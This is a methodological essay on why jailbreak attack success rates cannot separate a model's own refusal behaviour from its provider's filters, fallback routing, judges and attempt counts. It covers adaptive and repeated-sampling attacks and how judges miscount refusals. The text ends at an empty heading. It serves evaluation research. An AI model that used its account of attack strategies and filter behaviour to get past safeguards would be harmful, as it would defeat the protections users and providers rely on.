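# Comparing jailbreak resistance across model generations and providers when safety filters differ

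## The model, its filters and the deployed system

A jailbreak is an input meant to make an AI system give help that its safeguards should withhold, for instance with malware or a biological weapon. Companies, academic groups and government institutes measure resistance to jailbreaks by sending a system many such inputs and reporting how often harmful help comes back, which is called the attack success rate. When a model runs only on its provider's computers, testers reach it through the provider's own filters, which differ between providers and change over time. A lower rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a new model is safer than its predecessor or a competitor's model, although readers commonly interpret it that way.

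Suppose a tester sends 200 harmful requests to a provider's current model and gets harmful help with 40 of them, or 20%. The provider then releases a successor and, in the same week, installs a new filter in front of it. The tester repeats the 200 requests and gets help with 10, or 5%. The tester can't tell from this result whether the new model, the filter or both caused the drop. The successor may have learned to refuse more. It may refuse exactly as often as the old model did, with the filter stopping the other 30 requests. It could even be easier to jailbreak than the old model, with a filter strong enough to make up the difference.

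In 2025, Anthropic advised customers who often got refusals from Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1 to try the older Sonnet 4, which had "different usage restrictions" (*Handling stop reasons*, developer documentation). A test that found Sonnet 4.5 more resistant to jailbreaks than Sonnet 4 would have compared two sets of restrictions as well as two models.

"Model" here means the trained network alone, including any refusal behaviour it learned in training. A filter is a separate component, usually a classifier (a smaller AI system that sorts text into categories), that screens requests or responses and can block or reroute them. The deployed system is what users interact with, which is the model together with its filters, system prompt and settings. "Safeguards" covers everything that limits misuse: refusal training, filters, system prompts and account monitoring.

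One model can be used in several deployed systems. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, where it runs prompts and responses through an ensemble of classifiers. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes different cyber safeguards for the company's API (the interface through which programs send requests) and for Codex, its coding product.

### The path of one request

The model receives a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before the user's request. A tester who uses an API generally writes the system prompt or leaves it empty. In a consumer product, the provider writes it, often without showing it to users, and can change it overnight. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) counts three incidents in 2025 in which users of the platform X encountered a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. Grok's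 developer, xAI, attributed two of them to rogue employees and one to a bad update.

The input filter, if the provider has one, acts next. Providers report blocks differently. According to Google's *Safety settings*, a blocked request to a Gemini model fails with an error and a code such as "jailbreak" or "blocklist". On Google's cloud platform, the stated reason can also be "other" or unspecified, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*. Anthropic's API returns a successful but empty response instead of an error, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. The response includes the stop code "refusal" (the stop code gives the reason a response ended) and a policy category such as "cyber" or "bio", which may be blank.

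When a filter blocks a request, evaluators cannot see the score it assigned, the threshold the request crossed, or the answer the model would have given. The missing answer matters most for comparing models, because the model might well have refused by itself.

Default filter settings can also differ between model generations. Google lets developers adjust its filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content, dangerous content and jailbreaks, while its protections against core harms such as child abuse always stay on. For Gemini 2.5 and later models, the adjustable filters are off unless the developer turns them on. In an older version of its page on these settings, Google gave a default that blocked content with a medium or high probability of being unsafe. A tester who left the settings unchanged could therefore have compared an early Gemini model with its filters on and a later one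 with them off.

If the request gets through, the model answers or refuses. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a refusal by the model usually arrives as ordinary text, such as an apology or an explanation, and the stop code is reserved for classifiers. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a developer guide that Anthropic published in June, write instead that both kinds of refusal carry the same stop code and that the category field tells them apart. That field can be blank even when a classifier acted, so reading a sample by hand would help a tester sort refusals by origin. Older results may be impossible to sort, because an earlier version of the documentation, Anthropic's *Streaming refusals*, describes classifier refusals as having the stop code but no category.

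An output filter screens what the model writes. It can cut a response off partway, so the tester sees only a fragment, or withhold it entirely. Google warns that the content field is empty when a filter blocks streamed output. OpenAI explains in *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* that users of its products may notice only a delay while a further automated check runs, after which the response either continues or does not appear.

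The sequence of input filter, model and output filter is a simplification. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company replaced separate input and output classifiers with a single "exchange" classifier, which screens each output together with its input because some harmful outputs look innocent alone. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) describe a cascade in which classifiers that use little compute screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to classifiers that use more. They also combine external classifiers with linear probes, which are small classifiers that work on the model's internal activations. These probes depend on the model they are attached to, so the model and its filters are less separate than the definitions suggest.

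Instead of blocking a flagged request, a provider may use fallback, in which another model, usually a less capable one, answers in place of the model the user chose. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026, it sent traffic that its classifiers flagged as a cybersecurity risk to the older GPT-5.2, and OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* pointed users to the API request logs to see which model had responded. Anthropic has a similar arrangement, in which the response names the model that answered. A tester who stores only the text of each reply will attribute fallback replies to the wrong model. Testing software can prevent this if its users keep the records. For example, Inspect, an open tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), stores a classifier refusal under a separate stop code, "content_filter", along with the policy category.

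The last step applies to the account and may come much later. If suspicious cyber activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI can temporarily revoke access to its most cyber-capable models, and the tester then sees the error code "cyber_policy". The revocation applies to one end user if the customer labels its users individually; otherwise it may apply to the whole organisation. OpenAI also noted in an earlier version of its help page that the messages a user sees can depend on recent account activity. A jailbreak test sends hundreds or thousands of suspicious requests from one account, so later requests may face a stricter system than earlier ones.

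### Attack success rate, judges and kinds of attack

The attack success rate is the share of harmful goals, or of attempts, that a judge counts as successful attacks. The two rates can be very different. If a tester makes ten attempts at each of 100 harmful goals, and exactly one attempt succeeds for half of the goals, the rate is 5% of attempts and 50% of goals. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) counts attempts, so a goal attacked in several ways is counted several times in the denominator.

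The judge is the person, program or model that decides whether a response counts as a successful attack. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six widely used automated judges and starts from the observation that they define success differently. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, therefore ask researchers to state in each study what counted as a success. Judges can hardly differ on an empty response, which, as Franco remarks, can never count as harmful. A filter's block therefore lowers the measured success rate exactly as a refusal by the model does.

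A static attack applies a fixed transformation to a request, regardless of how the system responds. An adaptive attack revises its prompts based on the system's responses, including refusals and blocks. A universal jailbreak is one technique that works across many harmful requests of a given kind. Providers particularly worry about universal jailbreaks because an attacker who finds one can reuse it instead of starting again for each question. Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers mainly to defend against them.

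### New generations, point releases and silent updates

A within-family comparison compares successive models from one provider. The later model may be a new generation, with a new name or main version number, or a point release, which is a smaller revision within a generation. Franco treats Anthropic's move from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 as generational and Fable 5.1 as a point release. Both kinds of release change the model's name, so the tester knows there is something to compare.

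In a silent update, the provider changes the system behind a model name without announcing it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists several possible changes: further training, quantization (storing the parameters at lower precision, which saves money), distillation into another model, or a new system prompt. A change may also affect only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) covers providers that send part of their traffic to a substitute model, which no single response can reveal.

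Chauvin and colleagues tried to measure how common such changes are. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints (addresses that each serve one named model) at ten providers. They requested one token, the unit of text that a model produces, and recorded the log probabilities, which represent how likely the model is to produce each possible token. A lasting shift in these numbers suggests that something behind the endpoint has changed. The team found 37 suspected changes at seven providers. Of these, 34 involved open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the provider's filters. One was at xAI, and none were on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. When the team asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details.

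These are suspicions without ground truth, and the method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. It is also limited for studying jailbreaks, because the letter "x" does not trigger filters and retraining a separate classifier does not change the model's log probabilities. The lack of detected changes at the OpenAI endpoints is therefore decent evidence that those models stayed the same, but hardly any evidence about whether their filters did.

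Providers sometimes change a model's filters without changing its name. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier on Fable 5 and announced the change publicly. Even so, readers can't tell from a jailbreak result labelled only "Fable 5" which version of the classifier the tester faced.

### Why providers keep their filters private

A closed model's filters run on the provider's servers, and outsiders cannot download them or test them separately. Anthropic has disclosed more than most providers about how it builds one. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a "constitution" of rules that separates allowed from restricted content, training data developed from those rules, and a safety margin of requests that the classifier blocks even though they are very probably harmless. It does not include the classifier's threshold or the dataset. OpenAI also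 does not state the thresholds it uses in account monitoring.

The most obvious reason to keep classifiers and their thresholds secret is security. An attacker who had a copy of the classifier or knew its exact threshold could test attacks privately at almost no cost. Anthropic's billing rules fit this explanation. The company charges for some requests that its classifiers block before any output, including those in the biology category, and says it does this to disrupt attempts to circumvent its safeguards at scale. Providers probably have other motives too. The training data for a biology filter is likely to contain hazardous biological information, a good classifier is commercially valuable, and a published threshold would soon be out of date because providers constantly revise it.

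Keeping the filter secret also hinders honest testers. They cannot run it by itself to see what it would have caught. Once the provider replaces it, nobody outside the company can run the old version, so they cannot repeat an earlier test under the same conditions.

### Two questions

People use jailbreak results to answer two questions. The first is whether someone with an ordinary account can get harmful help from the deployed system. For this question, it doesn't matter which component stopped a request, so a block by the filter counts as much as a refusal by the model. A test through the API addresses this question directly, but only for the date, settings and attacks tested.

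The second is how robust the model itself is, meaning how often it would give harmful help without filters. This matters wherever the filters block less. Anthropic offers verified life scientists a more permissive set of biology safeguards, and OpenAI runs a reviewed access programme for cybersecurity work. Filters also don't cover every subject. According to Bricken and colleagues, when Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its classifiers blocked requests in three areas: offensive cybersecurity, biology and attempts to extract the model's summarised thinking. They did not cover fraud, so refusing requests for help with it depended mostly on the model's own training.

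A filter's block rate, which providers sometimes publish, answers neither question, partly because, as *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) points out, a prompt that passes the filter must still get a harmful response from the model. The model would have refused some of the blocked requests anyway. Counting these requires sending the same requests to the same model with the filter switched off, which usually takes the provider's cooperation if the model is closed.

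## Why one success rate cannot separate a model from its filters

### The success rate as a product

Take the simplest deployed system, one model behind one input filter. An attack succeeds only if the filter lets it through and the model then complies. The system's success rate is therefore a product:

system success rate = share of attacks that pass the filter × share of those that the model complies with

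An output filter adds a third factor, the share of harmful answers it lets through. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes deployed systems in the same way, with filters on the model's input and output. It counts an attack as successful only if neither filter flags it and a judge finds the final output harmful.

Suppose a provider's old filter blocks 20% of a set of attacks, and its old model complies with 10% of those that get through. The attacks' overall success rate is 80% × 10%, or 8%. The new filter blocks 70%, and the new model complies with 20% of those it receives, so the rate is 30% × 20%, or 6%. The new system is harder to jailbreak, although the new model complies twice as often. If the provider also added an output filter that withheld half of the harmful answers, the rate would fall to 3% without any change to the model.

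Assume for the moment that each model complies with the same share of attacks whichever filter stands in front of it. The success rates of all four combinations then follow:

| | Old filter (blocks 20%) | New filter (blocks 70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model (complies with 10%) | 8% | 3% |
| New model (complies with 20%) | 16% | 6% |

If the provider releases the new model and the new filter together, outsiders see only the 8% and the 6%. Either of the missing cells would show that the new model doubles the rate when the filter stays the same. Without those cells, outsiders can't rule out other explanations. The rate would also fall from 8% to 6% if the provider had kept the old filter and trained the model to comply with 7.5% of attacks instead of 10%, or if it had kept the old model and installed a filter that blocks 40%.

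Even with all four cells, the two-point drop does not divide uniquely between the model and the filter. If we swap the model first, the rate rises by 8 points and the new filter then removes 10. If we swap the filter first, it removes 5 points and the new model then adds 3. The new filter removes more points from the new model because that model complies more often, so there are more successes to prevent. A provider's claim that a filter cut the success rate by 10 points is therefore specific to the model the provider tested.

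In both rows of the table, the success rate with the new filter is three eighths of the rate with the old one. This ratio is constant only because the example assumes that a model's compliance doesn't depend on which attacks the filter lets through.

### When the filter and the model fail on the same attacks

The assumption that the filter and the model fail independently is probably false for most real systems. Both can easily recognise a bluntly worded request for malware, and both may miss a carefully disguised one.

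Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion cases. If all ten always fail on the same occasions, the combination fails 10% of the time, and nine of the techniques add nothing.

Software engineers studied the problem long before chatbots existed. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews research on systems such as reactor protection, in which the protection fails only if two separately written programs both fail. In one well-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million test cases. Versions failed together clearly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Even so, groups of three versions that decided by majority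 were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions.

Littlewood and colleagues explain these shared failures with a model by Eckhardt and Lee, in which some inputs are harder than others for almost any programmer. The chance that two programs both fail on an input then equals the product of their separate failure rates plus the variance of the difficulty across inputs. Since a variance can't be negative, multiplying the two rates understates the chance of a shared failure whenever difficulty varies.

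For two protections built by different methods, the extra term is a covariance, which measures whether the inputs that are hard for one are also hard for the other. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* points out that this covariance can be negative, in which case the pair is more reliable than it would be if the two failed independently. A filter and a model's refusal training are built by different methods, so their covariance could be positive or negative.

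In the following example, model failures and filter failures have a positive covariance. A tester sends 500 crude attacks and 500 subtle ones. The model complies with 2% of the crude attacks and 30% of the subtle ones, while the filter blocks 90% of the crude attacks and 20% of the subtle ones. Within each kind, the filter and the model fail independently.

| | Attacks | Blocked | Passed | Successes without the filter | Successes with the filter |
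|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 500 | 450 | 50 | 10 | 1 |
| Subtle | 500 | 100 | 400 | 150 | 120 |
| All | 1,000 | 550 | 450 | 160 | 121 |

Attacks succeed 16% of the time against the model alone and 12.1% of the time against the model with its filter. The filter lets 45% of attacks through, so if passing the filter and succeeding against the model were independent, the system's rate would be only 7.2%. The 4.9-point difference is the covariance between the two, which arises because the filter mostly removes attacks that the model would have refused anyway.

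The product formula still holds, but its second factor is now the attack success rate on only the attacks that this particular filter let through. Of the 450 attacks that passed, 121 succeeded, or 26.9%, and 45% × 26.9% is 12.1%. The 26.9% is far above the model's rate on the full set.

Calculating the success rate only over answered attacks can mislead a tester who compares the same model before and after the provider installs a filter. If the provider labels its blocks, the tester can try to correct for them by excluding the 550 blocked attacks and calculating a rate from the rest. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* reports rates of this kind, over the attempts that drew a non-empty response, next to the ordinary ones. In the example, the system's rate would fall from 16% to 12.1% after the filter was installed, but the rate among answered attacks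 would rise from 16% to 26.9%, which makes an unchanged model look much worse.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose the filter instead blocks 90% of the subtle attacks and 20% of the crude ones. It still blocks 550 attacks, but the 450 that pass are now 400 crude and 50 subtle, which produce 8 and 15 successes respectively. The system's rate is 2.3% and the rate among answered attacks is 5.1%, although the model's true rate is still 16%. Both patterns are plausible, as Xin and colleagues found signs of each when they ran published attacks against existing filters.

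Capability tests have a similar problem. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) compares Fable 5 with two older Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Fable 5 refused far more questions than either, so its raw scores mixed refusals with wrong answers. On the questions it answered, it matched or exceeded both older models' accuracy. On one set of medical questions with images, it scored 80.2%, compared with 62.3% and 55.0% for the older models. The study concludes that willingness to answer changed between releases but underlying capability did not.

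Separating refusals from errors is better than mixing them, but the conclusion holds only if the refused questions were about as hard as the answered ones, or if all the models were scored on the same subset of questions. Some refusals may also have come from the biology classifier that Anthropic released with Fable 5 rather than from the model.

### What the blocked attacks leave open

Statisticians would treat the blocked attacks as missing data, because the tester wants to know how each attack would have ended with the filter off and can't observe that for the blocked ones. Dividing by the answered share means assuming that these outcomes are "missing at random", so that whether an outcome is missing is unrelated to what it would have been. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) shows that under such an assumption the data determine a single value for the whole population.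 According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026), the assumption is rarely credible outside ideal randomised experiments. It is especially hard to defend for a filter, because developers build filters to pick out harmful requests.

Manski's alternative is to assume nothing about the missing outcomes. Call the measured success rate over all attacks *a* and the blocked share *b*. The model's own rate has a part that the tester saw and a part that the filter hid:

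model's own rate = *a* + *b* × (share of the blocked attacks that the model would have complied with)

The last share is unknown but must lie between 0 and 1, so the model's own rate lies between *a* and *a* + *b*. The same bounds hold with an output filter if *b* includes the attacks whose answers that filter withheld.

For the 1,000 crude and subtle attacks, the limits are 12.1% and 67.1%, and the true rate of 16% is near the lower one. In the two-generation example, the old model's rate lies between 8% and 28%, and the new model's between 6% and 76%, so the change could be anything from a fall of 22 points to a rise of 68. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that worst-case bounds on a difference often include zero. They do here, so we can't tell from the measured rates and block counts whether the new model is better or worse than the old one.

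The range is exactly as wide as the blocked share, so the more a filter blocks, the less an outside test reveals about the model. Sending a million attacks instead of a thousand would shrink the sampling error but leave the range just as wide. Manski argues that such problems need better data rather than more of the same. Rerunning a random sample of the blocked attacks with the filter off would be enough. In the first version of the example, the model would have complied with 39 of the 550 blocked attacks, or 7.1%. A provider that reran 100 of them would expect about seven successes, which would bring the estimate close to 16%.

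Without the provider's help, the tester can narrow the range only by assuming more. One possible assumption is that the model complies with blocked attacks no more often than with the ones that pass. The upper limit then becomes the rate among answered attacks, and the range for the first filter narrows to 12.1% to 26.9%, which still contains the true rate. For the filter that concentrates on subtle attacks, the same assumption gives a range of 2.3% to 5.1%, but the true rate is more than ten points higher. A tester who sees only the totals can't tell which of these situations applies. Stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility."

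The bounds also require a count of the filter's blocks. If the filter's refusals look just like the model's, the tester has to treat every ambiguous refusal as a possible block, and the upper bound may approach 100%. The bounds also depend on the judge's verdicts being correct. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that judge errors alone can make two equally robust systems look different.

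### Adaptive attacks and fallback

So far the list of attacks has been fixed, so the same prompts would have reached the model with or without the filter. An adaptive attack chooses new prompts based on earlier responses, and a block gives it different feedback from a refusal written by the model. In the tree-search attack that Franco used, for example, a program scores each response and continues from the prompts that look most promising. An empty response would presumably score poorly, so the search may drop a line of attack that the model would have complied with and spend its remaining attempts elsewhere.

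This weakens even the lower bound. Suppose a tester attacks 100 goals adaptively and succeeds on 12, but in 5 of those 12 cases the filter blocked an earlier attempt. Without the filter, those 5 attacks would have gone differently and might have failed. Another 40 attacks failed after at least one block and might have succeeded without the filter. Only the remaining 7 successes and 48 failures would have happened the same way (ignoring randomness in the responses). The model's own rate therefore lies between 7% and 52% of goals, whereas the simpler calculation would have put the lower bound at 12%.

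Fallback changes the formula in another way, because a flagged request can still succeed. If the filter reroutes a share *r* of the attacks to a fallback model, the system's rate is a mixture of two models' rates:

system success rate = (1 − *r*) × main model's rate on unflagged attacks + *r* × fallback model's rate on flagged attacks

An outright block is the special case in which the success rate on flagged attacks is zero. In the two-generation example, the new system's filter flags 70% of attacks, and the main model complies with 20% of the rest. If the fallback model complies with 5% of the flagged attacks, the system's rate is 6% + 3.5%, or 9.5%. If it complies with 30%, the system's rate is 27%, which is higher than the main model's rate with no filter.

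The provider may still have reduced the danger in that last case, since harmful help from a less capable model is often less useful to an attacker. The success rate doesn't reflect this because it counts both models' answers equally. The rate can also change when the provider replaces only the fallback model. A tester who knows which model wrote each answer can at least separate the two terms and then place the main model's own rate between 6% and 76%, the same range as for a filter that blocks.

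### What a within-family comparison holds fixed

Comparing models within one family avoids some of the difficulties of comparing models from different companies. The provider's usage policy may stay the same from one model to the next, and so forbid the same requests. The company may also use similar methods to train each model to refuse and run similar tests before release. The interface often stays the same too, which helps the tester count blocks consistently. Any of these could change between models, so a careful tester would check the policy and documentation that applied to each model.

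Other things usually change with the model. The new model may differ in size, and its training data and methods are likely to differ. Its filters and default settings may also be new. Chouldechova and colleagues include settings in their definition of the target system, including the system prompt, the limit on response length and the controls for how randomly the model picks its words. Under this definition, two tests of one named model with different settings are tests of two configurations of the system.

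The date of a test matters because attacks that were new when the old model was tested may be well known by the time its successor appears, and the successor's developers can train against them. The tester's tools also change. Franco used the same harmful goals, judges and gateway for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 but a different attacker model in the later round, and so describes the result as a comparison of target-attacker pairs.

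Testing both models in the same week removes the differences in attacks and tools. If the provider has also put its new filter in front of the old model, the tester sees the 3% and the 6% in the right-hand column of the table, and the comparison isolates the model. But it is hard to know whether the filters are the same, since two models on sale at the same time can have different restrictions, as Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 did.

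### The objection that only the whole system matters

An attacker with an ordinary account always faces the model and its filter together. Someone might therefore object that the filter is part of what the test measures, rather than a confound (an outside factor that distorts a comparison). Xin and colleagues similarly argue that studies of unfiltered models may have overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice, since at least one of the filters they tried could detect nearly every technique.

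For claims about deployed systems, the objection is right. If the success rate fell from 8% to 6%, the new system was harder to jailbreak with those attacks, under those settings and on that date. Removing the filter's contribution would give a company choosing between the two systems a worse answer, because nobody can buy the model without its filter.

A fall in a deployed system's success rate is a poor measure of how the model itself changed. Using it that way is the kind of mistake that Chouldechova and colleagues compare to a medical study that sets three-year survival under an old treatment against two-year survival under a new one. Both figures may be accurate, but their difference doesn't show which treatment is better.

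The problem is clearest in claims about training. A safety team that took the fall from 8% to 6% as evidence that its new refusal training worked would keep a method that had doubled the model's compliance with attacks. A defender of the whole-system view could reply that the provider may have relaxed the model's own refusals on purpose, relying on a strong filter so that the model would turn away fewer harmless requests. It would then be odd to call the result a failure of training, but the model would still rely more on its filter than before.

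That reliance matters wherever the provider relaxes the filter or the filter doesn't cover the subject. In the example, the new model complies with 20% of attacks without a filter, compared with 10% for the old one. A reader couldn't infer this from the 8% and 6% figures.

Predictions based on the published rates fail for a similar reason. Suppose the new filter in the example blocks too many harmless requests, and the provider goes back to the old one. Someone who knew only the two published rates might expect the success rate to return to about 8%, but the four-cell table gives 16%.

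Knowing the model's own rate would help with such a forecast but would not be enough. In the crude-and-subtle example, the two filters each block 55% of attacks and protect the same model, whose own rate is 16%, but the system's success rate is 12.1% with one filter and 2.3% with the other. To predict the effect of a replacement filter, the provider would have to know which attacks the filter blocks and how often the model complies with them.

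## Prompts, attempts and judges

Even without a filter, two tests of the same model can give very different success rates if the testers make different requests, allow a different number of attempts or judge the answers differently. If a tester changes any of these between an old model and its successor, a difference in success rates may come from the test rather than the models.

### When two rates are comparable

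Chouldechova and colleagues start from the fact that a success rate is an estimate. If 30 of 100 goals succeed against an old system and 20 against the new one, a reader who concludes that the new system is safer is generalising from those 100 goals to all the requests and attacks they represent. The comparison is then between two underlying probabilities that nobody has observed directly.

They set two conditions for such a comparison, and a larger sample doesn't help meet either one. "Conceptual coherence" means that comparing the two probabilities would make sense if we knew both exactly. "Measurement validity" means that each success rate accurately measures its probability.

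The tester needs a threat model with three parts to define the probability. The success criterion is the standard an ideal expert would use to decide which responses count as harmful help. The distribution of goals specifies the harmful requests of interest and how common each one is. The conditions specify what the attacker knows, what they can change, and what resources they have, including the number of attempts. In the test itself, a judge takes the place of the ideal expert, and a finite list of prompts represents the distribution of goals.

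A precise threat model can still be bad. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining a harmful response as any response containing the word "hibiscus". A tester could measure that without error and learn nothing about safety.

### The number of attempts

Their main case of incoherence is a 2023 study in which Huang and colleagues compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. An attack that searches for a suffix to add to the prompt scored 31%, and one that samples the model's answers under many settings scored 89%. But the suffix attack got one answer per goal, while the sampling attack got 392, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring program picked the most promising one for the judge.

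If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A prompt with a one-try success rate of 1% has a best-of-392 rate of 98%, meaning a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts on the same model. The 89% and the 31% measure different things, so their difference doesn't show which attack is better.

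Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the sampling attack on Llama 2 models, drawing 49 answers per prompt under every setting. For the 13B chat model, the one-try success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words). The best-of-49 rate rose with temperature because more prompts had at least a small chance of success, which is enough when an attacker has 49 tries.

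The same effect can distort a comparison between a system that relies on refusals and one that relies on a filter. Suppose system A has no filter, and its model complies with every goal in 20% of attempts. System B has an input filter that blocks 80 of 100 goals every time it sees them, and its model always complies with the other 20. Both systems have a one-try rate of 20%. If the tester repeats each prompt unchanged 50 times, system A's rate rises to almost 100%, while system B's stays at 20%. Neither figure is wrong, but a reader who knew only the one-try rates couldn't have predicted the difference. (An attacker who varies the wording may get past the filter too, so system B's advantage holds only for unchanged prompts.)

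Repetition alone can account for much of an attack's apparent strength. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered harmful prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model with a similar number of attempts. The two studies used different judges, so this comparison is rough. Nguyen and colleagues got a similar result at an ordinary temperature. None of their 50 unaltered requests succeeded against Llama 2 7B on a single try, but half succeeded at least once in 100 tries, according to the strictest of three judging methods. One author read the answers informally and estimated about 42%.

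The number of attempts can also reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues tested a fictional-scenario attack and a rewriting attack on Vicuna 7B, another small open-weight model. The fictional scenario scored 32% with one response per goal, and rewriting scored 64% with five searches of up to five rounds each. When the team allowed each attack at most five responses, the fictional scenario scored 66% and rewriting scored 16%. This change also cut the rewriting attack from five searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. Still, a tester who ran five rewriting searches on an old model and one on its successor could report a fall from 64% to 16% even if the two models were identical.

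### Prompts that break no policy

A prompt list can fail to represent the goals it is meant to cover. In 2024, Chu and colleagues published a widely cited evaluation with 160 prompts in 16 categories, which they drew from the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. Even without a jailbreak, 31% to 52% of the prompts succeeded on the first try, depending on the model, and as many as 94% did in some categories.

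Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that complying with many of them would not violate those policies under any reasonable reading. One example is a question about how adult content creators manage their online presence. The team also checked each of the ten prompts on political activities against the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying with one would clearly have violated the policy, complying with two clearly would not have, and the other seven were borderline. Many were only questions about whether the model could do something, such as write campaign material, rather than requests to do it. These prompts don't support Chu and colleagues' conclusion that jailbreaks worked especially well in this category despite OpenAI's ban. The prompt-by-prompt check covered only this category, so the share of harmless prompts in the whole set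 is unknown.

Harmless prompts can make a better model look less safe. Suppose 40 of 100 test prompts break no policy. The old model refuses all 40, and the new one answers them. Each model complies with 6 of the 60 harmful prompts. The reported success rate rises from 6% to 46%, although the new model gives no more harmful help. A filter that blocked the 40 harmless prompts would bring the rate back to 6% without preventing any harm.

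The mix of subjects also affects the overall success rate, particularly when a filter covers only some of them. If a filter cuts the success rate on biology from 20% to 2% and leaves fraud at 20%, the overall rate is 5.6% on a list with 80% biology prompts and 16.4% on a list with 80% fraud prompts. Comparing the two subjects is also risky, because test designers rarely check whether their prompts on different subjects are equally hard. A higher rate for fraud might only mean that the fraud prompts were easier.

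### How judge errors change the rate

Let α be the true success rate, meaning the share of responses that meet the success criterion. A judge makes two kinds of error, and two rates describe them. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it counts as successes. The judge then counts TPR × α of all responses correctly as successes and FPR × (1 − α) wrongly, so:

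expected measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

The measured rate equals α only if the judge makes no errors or if its two kinds of error happen to cancel out.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 0.5 and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The measured rates are still 0.46 and 0.60, because the judge's TPR and FPR differ between the systems. The only error rates that fit these figures are a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 for system A, and 0.90 and 0.30 for system B. For 100 responses from each, the counts are:

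| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 50 | 50 |
| Real successes that the judge counts | 38 | 45 |
| Real failures that the judge counts as successes | 8 | 15 |
| Measured successes | 46 | 60 |

A judge that is accurate overall may still make more errors on one system than on another. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that both of their judges often misclassified a particular kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. In another of their tests, a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%, which reverses the order of two models from the same provider.

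A tester who knows both error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For system A, this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5. The correction needs error rates for each system, so people have to label a sample of responses from both. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that studies report these rates separately for each system, and observe that few do.

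### Empty replies, block notices and mixed refusals

Filters change what a failed attack looks like, and judges may not handle every kind of failure equally well. A judge that looks for harmful content will rarely misread an empty reply. Keyword matching, an older method, counts a response as a success if it contains no refusal phrases, which, taken literally, includes every empty reply. A block notice could also count as a success if the list of refusal phrases came from models' own apologies and the provider words its notices differently. Huang and colleagues had a similar problem with a trained classifier, which flagged responses that consisted only of technical markers, and they had to remove these responses.

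StrongREJECT, a widely used set of scoring instructions, avoids this problem by treating a response with no relevant content as a refusal, which scores zero. But the judge also gives zero to any response that explicitly refuses, however specific and convincing the rest is. A model that declines and then answers anyway could therefore count as safe, as could a harmful answer that an output filter cuts off halfway and replaces with a notice. Keyword matching has the same weakness, because a single apology anywhere in the text is enough to classify the response as a refusal.

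These mistakes follow from the scoring rules, which don't show how often current judges make them. But even a modest difference between a judge's error rates on refusals and block notices could affect a comparison. In the two-generation example, the old system's filter blocks 20 of 100 attacks, its model refuses 72 and 8 succeed. The new system's filter blocks 70, its model refuses 24 and 6 succeed. Suppose the judge recognises every real success but wrongly counts 1% of written refusals and 10% of block notices as successes. The old system's measured rate is then 8 + 0.7 + 2, or 10.7%, and the new system's is 6 + 0.2 + 7, or 13.2%. The new system gets the worse score even though it is harder to jailbreak and the judge applies the same rule to both.

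A tester can prevent this error by using the stop code to count fully blocked answers as failed attempts, without sending them to the judge. Answers that a filter cut off partway still need reading, because the part that got through may be harmful.

### How much judges disagree

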